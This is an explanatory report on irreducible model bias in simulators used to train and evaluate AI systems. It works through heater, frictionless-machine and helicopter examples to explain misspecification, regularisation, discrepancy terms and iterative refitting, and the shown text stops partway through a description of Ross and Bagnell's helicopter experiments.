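# Irreducible model bias in simulators used to train or evaluate AI systems

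## What a simulator gets wrong, and what "irreducible" means

A simulator is a model that predicts how a system will respond to an action. It is used in place of the real system when real trials would be slow, expensive or dangerous. Developers use simulators to train AI systems, since a simulated robot can fall over without breaking anything, and to evaluate them before release. A simulator's error is systematic if it goes in the same direction every time the same situation occurs. Irreducible model bias is the systematic error that remains as long as the simulator is unchanged, however many trials are run in the real world.

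Some error of this kind is almost unavoidable. *Benchmarks for Reinforcement Learning with Biased Offline Data and Imperfect Simulators* (Linial, Tennenholtz and Shalit, 2024) attributes it to the simplifications designers make to keep a simulation computable. A weather simulator can be biased because nobody fully understands the atmosphere. A diabetes simulator may get the body's response to exercise wrong, and a driving simulator may leave out the gestures and facial expressions that show a pedestrian is about to cross. An AI system trained in such a simulator learns what works there, which may differ from what works in the real world.

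### The basic terms

Suppose a room has an electric heater whose dial has settings 0, 1, 2 and 3. The state describes the situation at a given moment, here the room's temperature. The action is the dial setting for the next hour. A simulator takes a state and an action and predicts the next state, which is the temperature an hour later, and the outcome that somebody cares about, such as warmth gained minus the cost of electricity. A policy is a rule for choosing an action in each state, such as "below 18 degrees, turn the dial to 2".

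In a simple simulator of this heater, each step of the dial might add the same number of degrees per hour, on top of some constant change. The simulator then has two adjustable numbers, a slope and an intercept. Calibration means setting these numbers so that the simulator's output matches real data, here a log of dial settings and measured temperature rises. Each pair of numbers gives a different simulator, and all these simulators together are the model family, in this case all straight lines.

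If the real heater follows one of those lines, calibration can in principle find it. Theorists often assume that the real system is in the simulator's family. *Provable Sim-to-real Transfer in Continuous Domain with Partial Observations* (2022), for example, uses a "realizability assumption", under which the real environment is one of the simulators in the set. A simulator is misspecified when no member of its family matches the real system. This can easily happen with the heater. Heat from a plain resistance heater grows with the square of the voltage, so suppose that the dial sets the voltage and that setting *a* warms the room by *a*² degrees in an hour. At settings 0 to 3, the true rises are 0, 1, 4 and 9 degrees, and no straight line passes through all four points.

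A wrong parameter value is a different fault from a misspecified family. Linial and colleagues built one of their test cases by setting gravity to 19.6 instead of 9.81 in the simulation of a running robot. That error is large, but recalibration could correct it because gravity is an adjustable parameter in the simulator. Recalibration cannot correct the heater model in the same way, because the model remains a straight line whatever its parameter values are.

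A simulator can also be wrong about things other than the next state. *A Survey of Sim-to-Real Methods in RL* (2025) sorts the differences between simulation and reality into four categories: the next state, the effect of actions, the reward (the score the system is meant to maximise) and the observations on which the system acts. *The Sim-to-Real Gap of Foundation Model Agents* (2026) applies the same categories to agents built on large pre-trained models. The sim-to-real gap is the difference between how a system performs in the simulator and in reality, whatever the cause.

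### Four kinds of error

Suppose the heater's simulator predicts a rise of 1.7 degrees, but the thermometer shows a rise of 1 degree. The gap could have at least four causes, which need different remedies.

Random variation comes from the room itself. Someone opens a door, or the neighbours turn on their heating, and the same setting gives a slightly different rise from one evening to the next. Statistics textbooks usually call the resulting error "irreducible error". Lecture notes from Carnegie Mellon University use the term for the error that even the true function makes because of noise, and use "estimation bias" for the error that arises when the fitted model belongs to a class far from the truth. *Assumption Lean Regression* (Berk, Buja and colleagues, 2018) makes the same distinction between noise, which "exists even if the true response surface is known", and nonlinearity, the distance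 between a curved true relationship and the straight line fitted to it. This report is not about irreducible error in the textbook sense. A simulator that predicted the average rise perfectly would have no bias, but its predictions would still be off on individual evenings.

Sampling noise comes from having little data. If the log holds only one evening per setting, a door left open on one of those evenings distorts the fitted slope. A second log would distort it differently, and with a long enough log the distortions average out.

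Regime shift arises when the conditions or the choices of action in the calibration data differ from those in deployment. Perhaps the occupant turned the dial up only when guests came, and the guests' body heat also warmed the room. In the log, the guests' warmth then looks like an effect of the heater. More data from such evenings would not correct the error, as Linial and colleagues show with a numerical example. A hidden condition holds two times in three. When it holds, action A succeeds half the time and action B a third of the time; when it does not, A succeeds a quarter of the time and B a sixth. A is better in both cases. But the operator who produced the log could see the condition, and chose B whenever it held and A whenever it did not. B therefore succeeds a third of the time in the log and A only a quarter, and B would still look better in a log of unlimited length. A randomised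 pilot, a short real-world trial that assigns actions at random, would show that A is better, with a success rate of 5/12 against 5/18 for B.

Residual bias is the error that remains in a fixed simulator no matter how much real-world interaction follows. The heater's simulator has it because its line cannot bend. *Mind the Sim-to-Real Gap & Think Like a Scientist* (Parikh, Levin-Konigsberg and colleagues, 2026) formally separates residual bias from regime shift and describes it as "irreducible by any further interaction with the real world". The paper includes both the error from using the wrong model family and the sampling noise from calibration. More data would average the noise away, but a simulator that nobody refits keeps whatever distortion was in its one calibration log, and that distortion becomes a constant error for any policy trained in it.

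### The straight line and the curved heater

We can isolate residual bias by removing the other errors. If the room has no random variation and we log each of the settings 0, 1 and 2 once, the measured rises are exactly 0, 1 and 4 degrees. Least squares, the standard fitting method, chooses the line with the smallest sum of squared errors. The average setting is 1 and the average rise is 5/3. Multiplying each setting's difference from the average by its rise and adding the results gives 4. The squared differences add up to 2, so the slope is 4/2 = 2. The line must pass through the point of averages, so the intercept is 5/3 − 2 = −1/3.

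This simulator predicts −1/3, 5/3 and 11/3 degrees. Its errors (prediction minus true value) are −1/3, +2/3 and −1/3. Logging each setting a thousand times would give the same three measured rises each time, so least squares would fit the same line.

The errors necessarily add up to zero. Berk and colleagues show that the nonlinearity always averages to zero over the data used to fit a least-squares line with an intercept, and that it is uncorrelated with the inputs. An analyst who checks only whether the simulator is right on average will therefore miss the bias at each setting. This bias also accumulates over time. At setting 1, the simulator overstates the warming by 2/3 of a degree every hour, so a six-hour simulation ends 4 degrees too warm, whereas random disturbances would partly cancel over the same period. Linial and colleagues warn of the same build-up in simulated robots, where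 small errors in each step can make long predictions completely wrong.

Outside the logged range the error is larger. At setting 3, which nobody has tried, the line gives 5.67 degrees against a true 9.

As data accumulate, a misspecified model such as the line converges to the best-fitting member of its family, which need not be the truth. For least squares, the best-fitting member is the one with the smallest average squared error over the situations from which the data come. For maximum likelihood, which picks the parameters that make the observed data most probable, lecture notes from Stanford University state that, under suitable conditions, the fit converges to the member with the smallest Kullback–Leibler divergence (a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another) from the truth. *Models as Approximations, Part I* (Buja, Berk and colleagues, 2014) traces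 the study of fitting under misspecification to work by Cox, Huber and others in the 1960s, which the econometrician Halbert White developed systematically from 1980. The statistician Cosma Shalizi, reviewing White's monograph on the subject, describes the result as a relaxed notion of consistency that requires only convergence to the best approximation.

A simulator can fit the data perfectly and still have a wrong parameter value. *Flow Matching Calibration for Simulation-Based Inference under Model Misspecification* (2025) describes a simulator whose output is always off by a fixed amount. Calibration compensates by shifting the parameter by the same amount in the opposite direction. The simulator then reproduces the data exactly, but the parameter, which was supposed to represent a physical quantity, is wrong by the size of the offset, and more data doesn't correct it. This is harmless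 to someone who only needs the output under unchanged conditions, but it matters once the calibrated parameter is used in another model or the offset changes.

### Where the bias comes from

The heater example has so far shown one source of bias, a restricted model family, and the smallest error this source allows can be computed. Over the three logged settings, the lowest average squared error any line can achieve is 2/9. *Mechanistic Tomography* (Erramilli, 2026) proves a general version of this in a different field, measuring what a neural network's internal components do. If no member of a family reproduces the true response, the distance from the truth to the nearest member is a lower bound on the error of every estimate from that family, even with noiseless measurements. A small family can still be adequate. In one of Erramilli's tests, fitting a single scale factor raised the accuracy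 of predictions on held-out trials from an R² of 0.818 to 0.960, where 1 is perfect. Erramilli advises enlarging the family only when the error on held-out trials stays above the noise and the larger family reduces it reproducibly.

A restricted family also makes the fit depend on where the calibration data lie. If the heater's simulator is calibrated only on settings 1 and 2, the line passes through both points exactly, with slope 3 and intercept −2, but it predicts that a heater switched off will cool the room by 2 degrees. Adding setting 0 to the log spreads the error across the three settings without removing it. Calibrating on settings 0 and 1 alone would have given slope 1. If the heater really followed a straight line, any two settings would have given the same answer. Buja and colleagues conclude that the "true" slope of a misspecified line depends partly on the inputs, and that if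 chance decides which inputs get into the log, the slope varies from log to log even when the system has no noise. This is also why regime shift and residual bias can be hard to tell apart in practice. A change in the settings people use exposes an error that the restricted family already had but that did not show in the calibration data.

The second source is regularisation, a penalty or smoothing that pulls a fitted model towards simpler or expected values. Analysts accept some bias from it because, without regularisation, a model fitted to sparse, noisy data varies widely from one log to the next. *Shrinkage-Constrained Functional Calibration for Complex Computer Models* (2026) describes a version for engineering simulators. The calibrated values revert to the engineers' best prior estimates, and any correction added to the simulator's output reverts to zero, unless other values are needed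 to fit the data. This is sensible when the prior estimates are good, but if they are wrong and the data are sparse, the simulator stays near the wrong values.

If we add a penalty of 2 times the squared slope to the heater's sum of squared errors and leave the intercept unpenalised, the denominator of the slope increases by 2. The slope then falls from 4/2 = 2 to 4/(2 + 2) = 1, and the intercept rises to 2/3.

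Suppose a planner uses the simulator to choose among settings 0, 1 and 2, where each degree of warmth adds 1 to the payoff and each step of the dial subtracts 1.5. The real payoffs are 0, −0.5 and 1, so setting 2 is best. The unpenalised line predicts −0.33, 0.17 and 0.67, which leads the planner to choose setting 2 correctly despite the line's bias. The penalised line predicts 0.67, 0.17 and −0.33, so a planner who follows it leaves the heater off and gets a payoff of 0 instead of 1.

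| Simulator | Rise at 0 | Rise at 1 | Rise at 2 | Rise at 3 | Setting chosen from 0, 1, 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real heater | 0 | 1 | 4 | 9 | 2 |
| Line, calibrated on 0, 1, 2 | −0.33 | 1.67 | 3.67 | 5.67 | 2 |
| Line, calibrated on 1, 2 | −2 | 1 | 4 | 7 | 2 |
| Line with penalty, calibrated on 0, 1, 2 | 0.67 | 1.67 | 2.67 | 3.67 | 0 |
| Curve with a squared term, calibrated on 0, 1, 2 | 0 | 1 | 4 | 9 | 2 |

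The size of a bias is thus a poor guide to the harm it does, because the harm depends on whether the error changes the order of the options. The line calibrated on settings 1 and 2 is off by 2 degrees at setting 0, the largest error in the table among the three available settings, yet it still leads to the right choice. The predicted payoff is also a poor guide, since it is 0.67 for both the good choice under the unpenalised line and the bad choice under the penalised one.

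Whether more data would remove the penalty's effect depends on how the fitting procedure scales the penalty. With *n* readings of each setting and the penalty held at 2, the slope is 4*n*/(2*n* + 2), which approaches 2 as *n* grows. It is 1.6 with four readings, enough to make setting 2 the predicted best, 1.8 with nine and 1.98 with ninety-nine. Lecture notes from the University of Toronto use this form of penalised regression, in which the penalty stays constant while the data term grows. Slides from Queen Mary University of London use a form that averages the squared errors over the number of observations before adding the penalty. For a fixed penalty setting, this is equivalent to a penalty that grows in proportion to the data, so the heater's slope is 4*n*/(2*n* + 2*n*), which is 1 for every *n*. Both forms are common, so a reader told only that a simulator "was regularised" cannot tell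 whether a larger data set would have removed the resulting bias. Analysts who choose the penalty afresh on held-out data as the data set grows can avoid the problem, since they can lower the penalty.

The third source is limited calibration data. *Real-to-Sim Calibration of Bosch Etching Simulators with Few-Shot XSEM Data* (2026) calibrated a simulator of a process for cutting deep, narrow structures into silicon, using between 6 and 14 real cross-sections imaged under an electron microscope. Over three independent splits of the data, the depth, angle and overall errors on held-out samples all fell substantially as the number of calibration samples rose from 6 to 10. A simulator frozen after 6 samples would have kept the extra error as residual bias, even though four more samples could remove it without any change to the simulator family.

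Scarce data also limit what a richer family can do. Adding a squared term to the heater's simulator expands its family to all parabolas, which include the true curve. An unpenalised fit to three noiseless readings then recovers *a*² exactly, including the 9 degrees at setting 3. With readings only at settings 1 and 2, infinitely many parabolas fit perfectly, and their predictions at setting 0 can differ by any amount. The parabola is also more sensitive to noise. If a disturbance adds half a degree to the single reading at setting 2, the parabola's prediction at setting 3 moves by 1.5 degrees and the straight line's by only 0.67. The parabola's prediction of 10.5 is still much closer to the true 9 than the line's 6.33, but with a gentler curve and a noisier room, the line could be closer. This is often why designers keep to a simple family.

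### Irreducible relative to what

Whether an error is irreducible depends on what stays fixed. If the simulator is fixed at slope 2 and intercept −1/3, nothing that happens in the room changes its error of +2/3 at setting 1. If the analyst may refit the simulator, but only with straight lines, new data can remove frozen sampling noise and move the error from one setting to another, but the mean squared error over the three settings cannot fall below 2/9. If the fitting procedure is also fixed, and its penalty grows with the data, refitting does not reach even the best line. If the analyst may use other families of models, adding a squared term removes the error entirely, given enough data to estimate that term precisely.

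Parikh and colleagues' phrase about further interaction with the real world therefore holds only if nobody uses that interaction to rebuild the simulator. It is also a claim about the simulator, not about what people can know. Anyone who runs the heater at setting 1 for a few evenings learns that the rise is 1 degree, and can plan with that value instead of the simulated 1.67. This works only for actions that someone has tried. For setting 3, the planner has only the line's value of 5.67 and no measurement to check it against.

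## A simple machine without friction: more data and a wrong answer

The slope of the heater's line was only a number that made the line fit. But in many simulators a parameter stands for a physical quantity, such as the efficiency of a machine, and engineers want its true value to use elsewhere. *Learning about Physical Parameters* (Brynjarsdottir and O'Hagan, 2014) studies how calibration affects such a parameter when the simulator leaves something out. Its example is a machine that turns effort into work. *Inverting an Imperfect Model* (O'Hagan, 2015), a set of lecture slides, gives the equations and a series of results.

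The simulator has one parameter, the efficiency β, and predicts that an effort *x* produces β*x* units of work. The real machine loses some work to friction and produces 0.65*x*/(1 + 0.05*x*). At very small efforts the denominator is close to 1, so each unit of effort yields about 0.65 units of work, which is the machine's true efficiency. Friction takes a larger share of the work as effort grows. At effort 4 the real machine produces 2.17 units, while a frictionless machine with the same efficiency would produce 2.6.

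### Ninety-one readings and the wrong efficiency

Suppose an analyst ignores friction and fits a straight line through the origin. The least-squares slope is the sum of effort times work, divided by the sum of squared efforts. This is an average of the work-to-effort ratios, weighted by squared effort. On the real machine that ratio is 0.62 at effort 1, 0.59 at effort 2 and 0.54 at effort 4. Every ratio is below 0.65, so their average must be too. With unlimited readings spread evenly from 0 to 4, the slope converges to 0.566, the slope of the best-fitting line through the origin.

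O'Hagan fitted this line to noisy readings over three ranges of effort. He used Bayesian statistics, which combines a prior distribution (how plausible each value of the efficiency is before seeing the data) with the data to give a posterior distribution (how plausible each value is afterwards). The table gives his estimates, with the posterior standard deviation in brackets.

| Range of effort | 11 readings | 31 readings | 91 readings | Unlimited readings |
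|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 to 2 | 0.549 (0.063) | 0.656 (0.038) | 0.611 (0.021) | 0.605 (0) |
| 0.1 to 4 | 0.562 (0.029) | 0.570 (0.017) | 0.571 (0.012) | 0.565 (0) |
| 2 to 6 | 0.533 (0.023) | 0.529 (0.011) | 0.528 (0.007) | 0.529 (0) |

For efforts from 0.1 to 4, the estimate barely moves as readings accumulate, but its spread shrinks. The true value of 0.65 is three standard deviations from the estimate with 11 readings and more than six with 91. For efforts from 2 to 6, where friction is stronger, it is 17 standard deviations away with 91 readings, so an analyst who trusted that posterior would rule out the true value. In the narrow range, the estimate from 31 readings was almost exactly right, at 0.656, but only by luck. With 91 readings it was 0.611, converging to 0.605.

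The data give little sign that the model is wrong. The spreads in the table are roughly what measurement noise of a quarter of a unit per reading would produce, and the best line is off by at most a tenth of a unit over efforts from 0 to 4. O'Hagan remarks that even for this machine, seeing any curvature takes a lot of data.

Calibrating on separate parts of the data can reveal a misspecified simulator. Wilkinson and Lanyon (2023), in *An Introduction to the Calibration of Computer Models*, note that such a simulator may give incompatible parameter values for data collected under different conditions. With 91 readings in each range, the low efforts give 0.611 and the high efforts 0.528, a gap of almost four standard deviations, which is hard to attribute to noise. With 11 readings, the same comparison gives 0.549 and 0.533, and the analyst would see nothing wrong. Using only the low efforts,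 where friction matters least, reduces the bias but doesn't remove it. It also lowers precision, since the spread at 91 readings is three times as wide as for the high efforts.

O'Hagan's second example has two parameters, and a wider range of data improves some estimates but worsens another. An object in a hot medium warms up, then cools as the medium cools. The simulator wrongly assumes that the medium cools exponentially. Calibrated on 91 readings taken before time 1, it predicts a peak temperature of 19.4 at time 5.0, but the real peak is 12.2 at time 2.2. Readings up to time 4 cover the peak and bring the estimates to 11.9 and 2.5. But they also raise the estimated initial heating rate from 10.6 to 12.8, when the true rate is 10.

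### Adding a discrepancy term

In 2001 Kennedy and O’Hagan, in *Bayesian Calibration of Computer Models*, proposed a remedy that became the standard starting point for this problem. They add a separate function to the simulator to represent what its equations leave out. For the machine,

observed work = β*x* + δ(*x*) + noise,

where δ(*x*) is the discrepancy term. Nobody knows its formula, so Kennedy and O'Hagan model it as a Gaussian process, a probability distribution over whole curves in which the values at neighbouring points tend to be similar. The process has mean zero, so before seeing any data the analyst expects no correction in either direction. The data then determine the efficiency and the correction together.

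This works well within the range of the data. O'Hagan reports that with readings at efforts between 0 and 4, the prediction at effort 1.5 improves as readings are added. The frictionless line predicts 0.85 units there, against a true value of 0.91, and its error stays the same size as readings are added.

The correction can also change what a planner does. Suppose each unit of effort costs half a unit of work. In the frictionless simulator with efficiency 0.565, every extra unit of effort adds 0.065 to the net gain, so a policy trained there would choose the largest effort available. On the real machine, the net gain peaks at an effort of about 2.8, falls to zero at 6 and is negative beyond 6. A simulator with a well-estimated discrepancy term has the same peak, because 2.8 is within the range of the data.

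The efficiency estimate improves much less. Its posterior is far wider than before and no longer concentrates around a wrong value as data accumulate, but in O'Hagan's results it still misses the true value of 0.65.

More readings between efforts 0 and 4 also fail to improve extrapolation to effort 6. O'Hagan judges the prediction at effort 6 acceptable but finds that predictions get worse at larger efforts. Far from the data, the Gaussian process returns to its mean of zero, which leaves only the calibrated simulator. At effort 20, the real machine produces 6.5 units, but a frictionless simulator with an efficiency of 0.57 predicts 11.4.

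### Why output data cannot separate efficiency from friction

Suppose the analyst knew the real machine's output exactly at every effort *x* from 0 to 4. For any efficiency β, the analyst could still make the sum of β*x* and the correction δ(*x*) match that output, by setting δ(*x*) to the real output minus β*x*. Statisticians say that such a parameter is not identifiable. The table shows the corrections that three different efficiencies require.

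| Effort | Real output | Correction if β = 0.50 | Correction if β = 0.57 | Correction if β = 0.65 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.62 | +0.12 | +0.05 | −0.03 |
| 2 | 1.18 | +0.18 | +0.04 | −0.12 |
| 4 | 2.17 | +0.17 | −0.11 | −0.43 |
| 6 | 3.00 | 0.00 | −0.42 | −0.90 |

Each column of corrections, added to its own straight line, gives the real output exactly, so an exact fit does not identify the true efficiency. Correctly predicting a single new point would not identify it either. At effort 6, an efficiency of 0.50 needs no correction, yet 0.50 is further from the true value than 0.57.

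The choice between the columns depends on the prior. A Gaussian process with mean zero makes small corrections on both sides of zero more plausible than a large one that always points the same way, so over efforts from 0 to 4 it favours efficiencies near 0.57. The true efficiency needs a correction that is negative everywhere and grows in size with effort. Friction behaves this way, but the prior doesn't lead the analyst to expect it. Wilkinson and Lanyon observe that assumptions about the discrepancy, often implicit, frequently determine the posterior for the parameter. Their rule of thumb is that a discrepancy model can correct a simulator's predictions, but correcting inferences about its parameters is much harder.

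Knowledge about friction can help separate β from the discrepancy. O'Hagan imposed four conditions on the Gaussian process: the discrepancy is zero at zero effort, its slope there is also zero, and its slope is negative at efforts 0.5 and 1.5. These conditions mean that an idle machine loses nothing, losses are negligible for the smallest efforts, and they grow from there. The condition on the slope at zero does much to identify β, because the slope of the real output at the origin is β plus the slope of the discrepancy. Data near the origin determine only this sum, 0.65, so if the discrepancy's slope is zero, β must be 0.65. Brynjarsdottir and O'Hagan recovered the true parameter only with realistic priors of this kind.

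The conditions came from an understanding of machines, not from the readings. They also provide little information about effort 6 or effort 20. O'Hagan considers extrapolation harder because it requires good prior knowledge of the discrepancy both inside and outside the calibration range.

Statisticians have proposed other ways to get a unique answer. Rui Tuo and Jeff Wu define the "true" parameter as the one that brings the simulator closest to reality on average, which for the machine is 0.566. Li and Xiong (2022), in *Physical Parameter Calibration*, consider this definition perfect for a tuning parameter, which has no physical meaning and exists only to improve the fit, but unsuitable for a quantity such as efficiency. Matthew Plumlee instead requires the discrepancy to be uncorrelated, in a certain sense, with the effect of changing the parameter. For a line through the origin, this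 means that effort times discrepancy must average to zero. The least-squares slope is defined by the same condition, so Plumlee's requirement also gives 0.566 for this machine.

Li and Xiong split the discrepancy into a part that remains even at the true parameter value and a part that comes from using a wrong value. They prove that this makes the parameter identifiable, provided that the analyst fixes in advance the average of the first part over some region of inputs. They suggest zero if no better information is available. In one of their tests, the real system is 3*x* plus a sine wave, for *x* between 0 and 1, and the simulator is θ*x*. The least-squares estimate of θ would approach 2.52 as data accumulated. With 31 readings and little noise, their method gave 2.997 on average, against the true value of 3.

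The sine wave, however, averages exactly zero over that interval, so the default assumption was correct. It is wrong for O'Hagan's machine, where friction lowers output by an average of 0.15 units over efforts from 0 to 4. An analyst who supplied that figure would recover 0.65, but one who kept the default of zero would get 0.575, hardly better than the plain line. Li and Xiong also let the analyst apply the zero average only to a region where the simulator is known to be more accurate. Restricting it to efforts below 1 would give 0.63.

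*Bayesian Calibration of Computer Experiments and Extrapolation* (Li and Xiong, 2026) extends this method with a further term for effects that are not proportional to the error in the parameter. The paper reports that the extended method accurately predicted how multilayer mirrors for chip-making machines respond to temperatures far above those in the training data, and that it did so better than existing calibration methods. This is encouraging evidence that extrapolation can succeed when the physical parameter is about right, though the analyst must still fix the average discrepancy beforehand.

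### A perfect fit with a biased parameter

With enough readings, the curvature in the machine's output would eventually show that the straight-line model is wrong. More readings don't reveal the error in the simulator with a constant offset, described earlier, because the calibrated parameter absorbs the offset and leaves no pattern in the errors. Splitting the data doesn't help, since every part gives the same wrong value.

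This simulator is not misspecified by the usual statistical definition, because one of its parameter values reproduces the data. *Flow Matching Calibration for Simulation-Based Inference under Model Misspecification* argues that this definition guarantees little when the parameter has a real-world meaning, and adopts a broader one that counts any serious mismatch between the process the simulator assumes and the process that produced the data. A simulator can reproduce the outputs seen so far even if its mechanism is wrong, and its predictions can then fail when the real mechanism changes, such as when the machine is oiled.

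### Measuring the parameter directly

The missing information can also come from measurements of the parameter itself. A workshop might have many machines of different efficiencies. For ten of them, an engineer has measured the efficiency on a test rig and also logged the output in normal use. Fitting the frictionless simulator to the ten logs gives efficiencies consistently lower than the measured ones. The engineer can learn the size of this gap and use it to correct the estimate for an eleventh machine that has only a log. With a single machine this would be pointless, because anyone who had measured its efficiency would not need to infer it.

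Several recent methods apply this idea to simulation-based inference, in which a neural network learns from many simulated examples to infer parameters from outputs. The network may learn the simulator perfectly and still give biased answers on real data. RoPE, a method that Wehenkel and colleagues published in 2025, uses a small set of real observations with known parameters to match real outputs to simulated ones. It matches them by optimal transport, a technique for pairing two sets of points with the smallest total mismatch. For each real output, RoPE then averages the network's answers for the simulated outputs matched to it.

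This is valid only if the real output contains no information about the parameter that the corresponding simulated output lacks. The assumption fails, for example, when the simulator ignores one of the parameters. RoPE also needs a batch of new observations at once. Senouf and colleagues removed this restriction in a 2025 follow-up.

Two later methods do not rely on the assumption. MFNPE, from Krouglova and colleagues, trains the network on simulations and then continues training it on the real pairs. FMCPE, introduced in the flow-matching paper, learns two corrections. The first turns a real output into one that the simulator could plausibly have produced, so the network receives the kind of input it was trained on. The second shifts the network's answer towards the measured parameters. Both corrections use flow matching, which trains a neural network to move samples gradually from one probability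 distribution to another.

The paper compared FMCPE with RoPE, MFNPE and a network trained on the real pairs alone, using 10, 50, 200 or 1,000 pairs. It used four test problems:

- an artificial problem with three parameters and normally distributed data
- a pendulum whose simulator omits friction, where the task is to infer the amplitude and natural frequency of the swing
- a physical wind tunnel, where the task is to infer the angle of a hatch from air pressure
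- a physical light tunnel, where the task is to infer the colour of a lamp and the effect of two polarising filters from camera images

Every method's error fell as the number of pairs grew. For the pendulum and the light tunnel, the network without a simulator performed poorly even with 1,000 pairs, so a biased simulator still contributed useful information. The paper reports that FMCPE did best overall, and that its advantage was clearest on the two physical systems when pairs were few. On the pendulum, MFNPE often gave narrow posteriors that missed the true value, the same confident error as in O'Hagan's table. The missing friction mainly distorted the amplitude estimate and left the frequency estimate accurate, because damping shrinks the swings but hardly changes their timing.

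On the artificial problem with few pairs, RoPE came closer than its rivals to passing a standard test of whether posteriors are too narrow, too wide or skewed, but it did not improve with more pairs. The paper attributes this to regularisation in the matching step, which pulls RoPE's answers towards the prior. Doing well on this test does not show that a method has learned from the data, because a method that always returned the prior would also pass. FMCPE's developers ran these comparisons, so an independent trial could rank the methods differently.

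All three methods correct the inference about the parameter but leave the simulator's equations unchanged. If one of them recovered the machine's true efficiency of 0.65 and a developer entered it into the frictionless simulator, the simulator would predict 2.6 units at effort 4, where the real machine produces 2.17. The biased efficiency of 0.565 gives a closer prediction of 2.26. With either value, a policy trained in the simulator would choose the largest effort available, because the simulator still has no friction.

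## A helicopter outside the model family: refitting where the policy flies

A policy trained in the frictionless simulator chooses the largest effort available, which takes the machine far outside the range where anyone measured it. Engineers face the same problem whenever they record how a system behaves, fit a simulator to the data and compute the best policy for that simulator. The policy acts differently from whoever produced the data, so it takes the system into states that the data barely cover. Ross and Bagnell studied this problem in *Agnostic System Identification for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2012) and tested their solution on helicopter aerobatics.

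Textbook methods vary the controls to try to collect data on every state and action. They guarantee a good policy only if some model in the family matches the real system. No linear model, in which the next state is a weighted sum of the current state and the controls, matches a helicopter. Ross and Bagnell asked what an engineer can still guarantee in that case.

### Why one batch of data fails

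Ross and Bagnell first analyse a simple procedure they call Batch. The engineer draws states and actions from an exploration distribution, such as the flights of an expert pilot, and records what the helicopter does next. The engineer then picks the best-fitting member of the model family and computes the best policy for it. The real cost of this policy, π̂, compares with that of any other policy π′ as follows:

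*J*(π̂) ≤ *J*(π′) + *p* + ½(*ĉ* + *c*) × *H* × (*m* + *g*)

- *J* is the expected total cost of flying a policy in the real system.
- *p* is the planning error, meaning how far π̂ falls short of π′ inside the model.
- *m* is the average error of the best-fitting member over the exploration data.
- *g* is the error from having limited data, and it shrinks to zero as data accumulate.
- *c* measures how poorly the exploration data cover what π′ does. If π′ spends a tenth of its time on a manoeuvre that makes up a hundredth of the data, *c* is at least 10.
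- *ĉ* is the same measure for π̂.
- *H* converts one-step prediction errors into total cost.

The main weakness of Batch is *ĉ*, which is unknown in advance and which planning tends to make large. Where data are scarce, the model may badly underestimate the cost of flying, and a planner that minimises predicted cost will steer the helicopter there. If the data come from an existing controller, the new policy can be arbitrarily worse than that controller. More data of the same kind reduce *g* but not *ĉ* or *m*. Spreading the data evenly over all states and actions limits *ĉ*, but the limit grows with the number of states and actions. This helicopter's state alone consists of 21 numbers.

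### Collect, pool, refit, replan

Ross and Bagnell's solution adapts DAgger (Dataset Aggregation), an earlier method for teaching a policy to imitate an expert. It works as follows:

1. Start with an initial model and compute the best policy for it.
2. Collect new samples from the real system, half from flying the current policy and half from the exploration distribution.
3. Add them to all earlier samples.
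4. Refit the model to the whole pool.
5. Compute the best policy for the new model and return to step 2.

At the end, the engineer can use the best policy found along the way or pick one of the policies at random for each flight. The guarantee covers both options. The last policy often does equally well.

Engineers already worked in roughly this way. In 2005, Pieter Abbeel and Andrew Ng analysed a version that used expert flights only in the first round and proved that it works when the model family contains the real system. Ross and Bagnell's main change is the even split in step 2. Without it, the expert's flights become a tiny fraction of the pool, and refitting can favour models that are accurate only where a mediocre policy already flies.

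With the new procedure, the bound becomes

*J*(π̂) ≤ *J*(π′) + *p* + *c* × *H* × (*m* + *r*)

The factor *ĉ* is gone because the model now learns from the states its own policies visit. The new term *r* is the average regret, meaning how much worse the successive models predicted than the best single model chosen in hindsight, and it approaches zero as the rounds continue. The term *m* is again the error of the best-fitting model in the family, now measured on the pooled data. More rounds do not remove this error, because it depends on what the family can express.

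The bound is loose. With a discount factor of 0.99 (each step counts 1% less than the one before) and costs between 0 and 1 per step, *H* is 9,900, although the total cost cannot exceed 100. Even with perfect coverage (*c* = 1), the bound is uninformative unless *m* is below about 0.01, on a scale where 2 means completely wrong. The bound is more useful for showing which errors remain than for predicting performance.

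Li and Yang (2023), in *On the Model-Misspecification in Reinforcement Learning*, reach a similar result for algorithms that learn over many episodes in the real system. Over *K* episodes, the total shortfall against the best policy grows no faster than √*K* + *K*ζ, up to factors for episode length and the complexity of the family. Here ζ is the misspecification error, averaged over the states that policies visit. Ignoring those factors, with ζ at 0.01, both terms equal 100 after 10,000 episodes. After a million episodes, the learning term √*K* is 1,000 and the misspecification term *K*ζ is 10,000. The bound on the loss per episode therefore approaches ζ instead of zero. The result holds even if the model is badly wrong in states that the policies rarely reach.

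### The same procedure on the machine

The machine with friction shows how a planner can choose badly even with the best-fitting member of the family. Suppose the planner can choose any effort up to 10, each unit of effort again subtracts half a unit of work from the net gain, and the family consists of straight lines through the origin. Calibration on efforts from 0 to 4 gives a slope of 0.566. Since this is above 0.5, the planner chooses the maximum effort, 10, and predicts a net gain of 0.66. The real machine produces 4.33 units of work at that effort, for a net loss of 0.67.

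In the first round, the engineer collects equal numbers of readings at effort 10 and at efforts spread from 0 to 4. The refitted slope is 0.44, so the planner chooses zero effort and the loss disappears. But the best choice is an effort of about 2.8, with a net gain of 0.20. The planner can't find it with a straight-line model, because the net gain under a straight line either rises or falls over the whole range of effort.

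Further rounds do not help. Readings at zero effort contain no information about the slope, while the new readings between 0 and 4 slowly pull it up again. After 19 rounds the slope passes 0.5 and the planner tries effort 10 again. In the long run, this happens in about one round out of 19. Ross and Bagnell write that either the procedure finds good policies, or no model in the family fits the pooled data well and "we need a better model class". For the machine, a family that includes friction would contain the real curve and lead the planner to 2.8.

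### The helicopter tests

Ross and Bagnell used Abbeel and Ng's flight simulator as the real system, in place of a physical helicopter, and fitted linear models to its output. The simulated helicopter had four controls, and random forces and torques disturbed it at every step. The two tasks were to hover for 20 seconds and to fly a "nose-in funnel", four rotations around a vertical axis with the nose pointing inwards.

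Ross and Bagnell compared the iterative procedure with Batch, using three exploration distributions: small random deviations from the desired flight path, flights by an expert controller, and flights by the same controller with noise added to its commands. For hovering, each method collected 100 samples per round, over 50 rounds without control delay and 100 rounds with a one-step delay. No model based only on the current state can represent the dynamics this delay creates. For the funnel, each method collected 500 samples per round over 100 rounds. They repeated every experiment with 20 random seeds.

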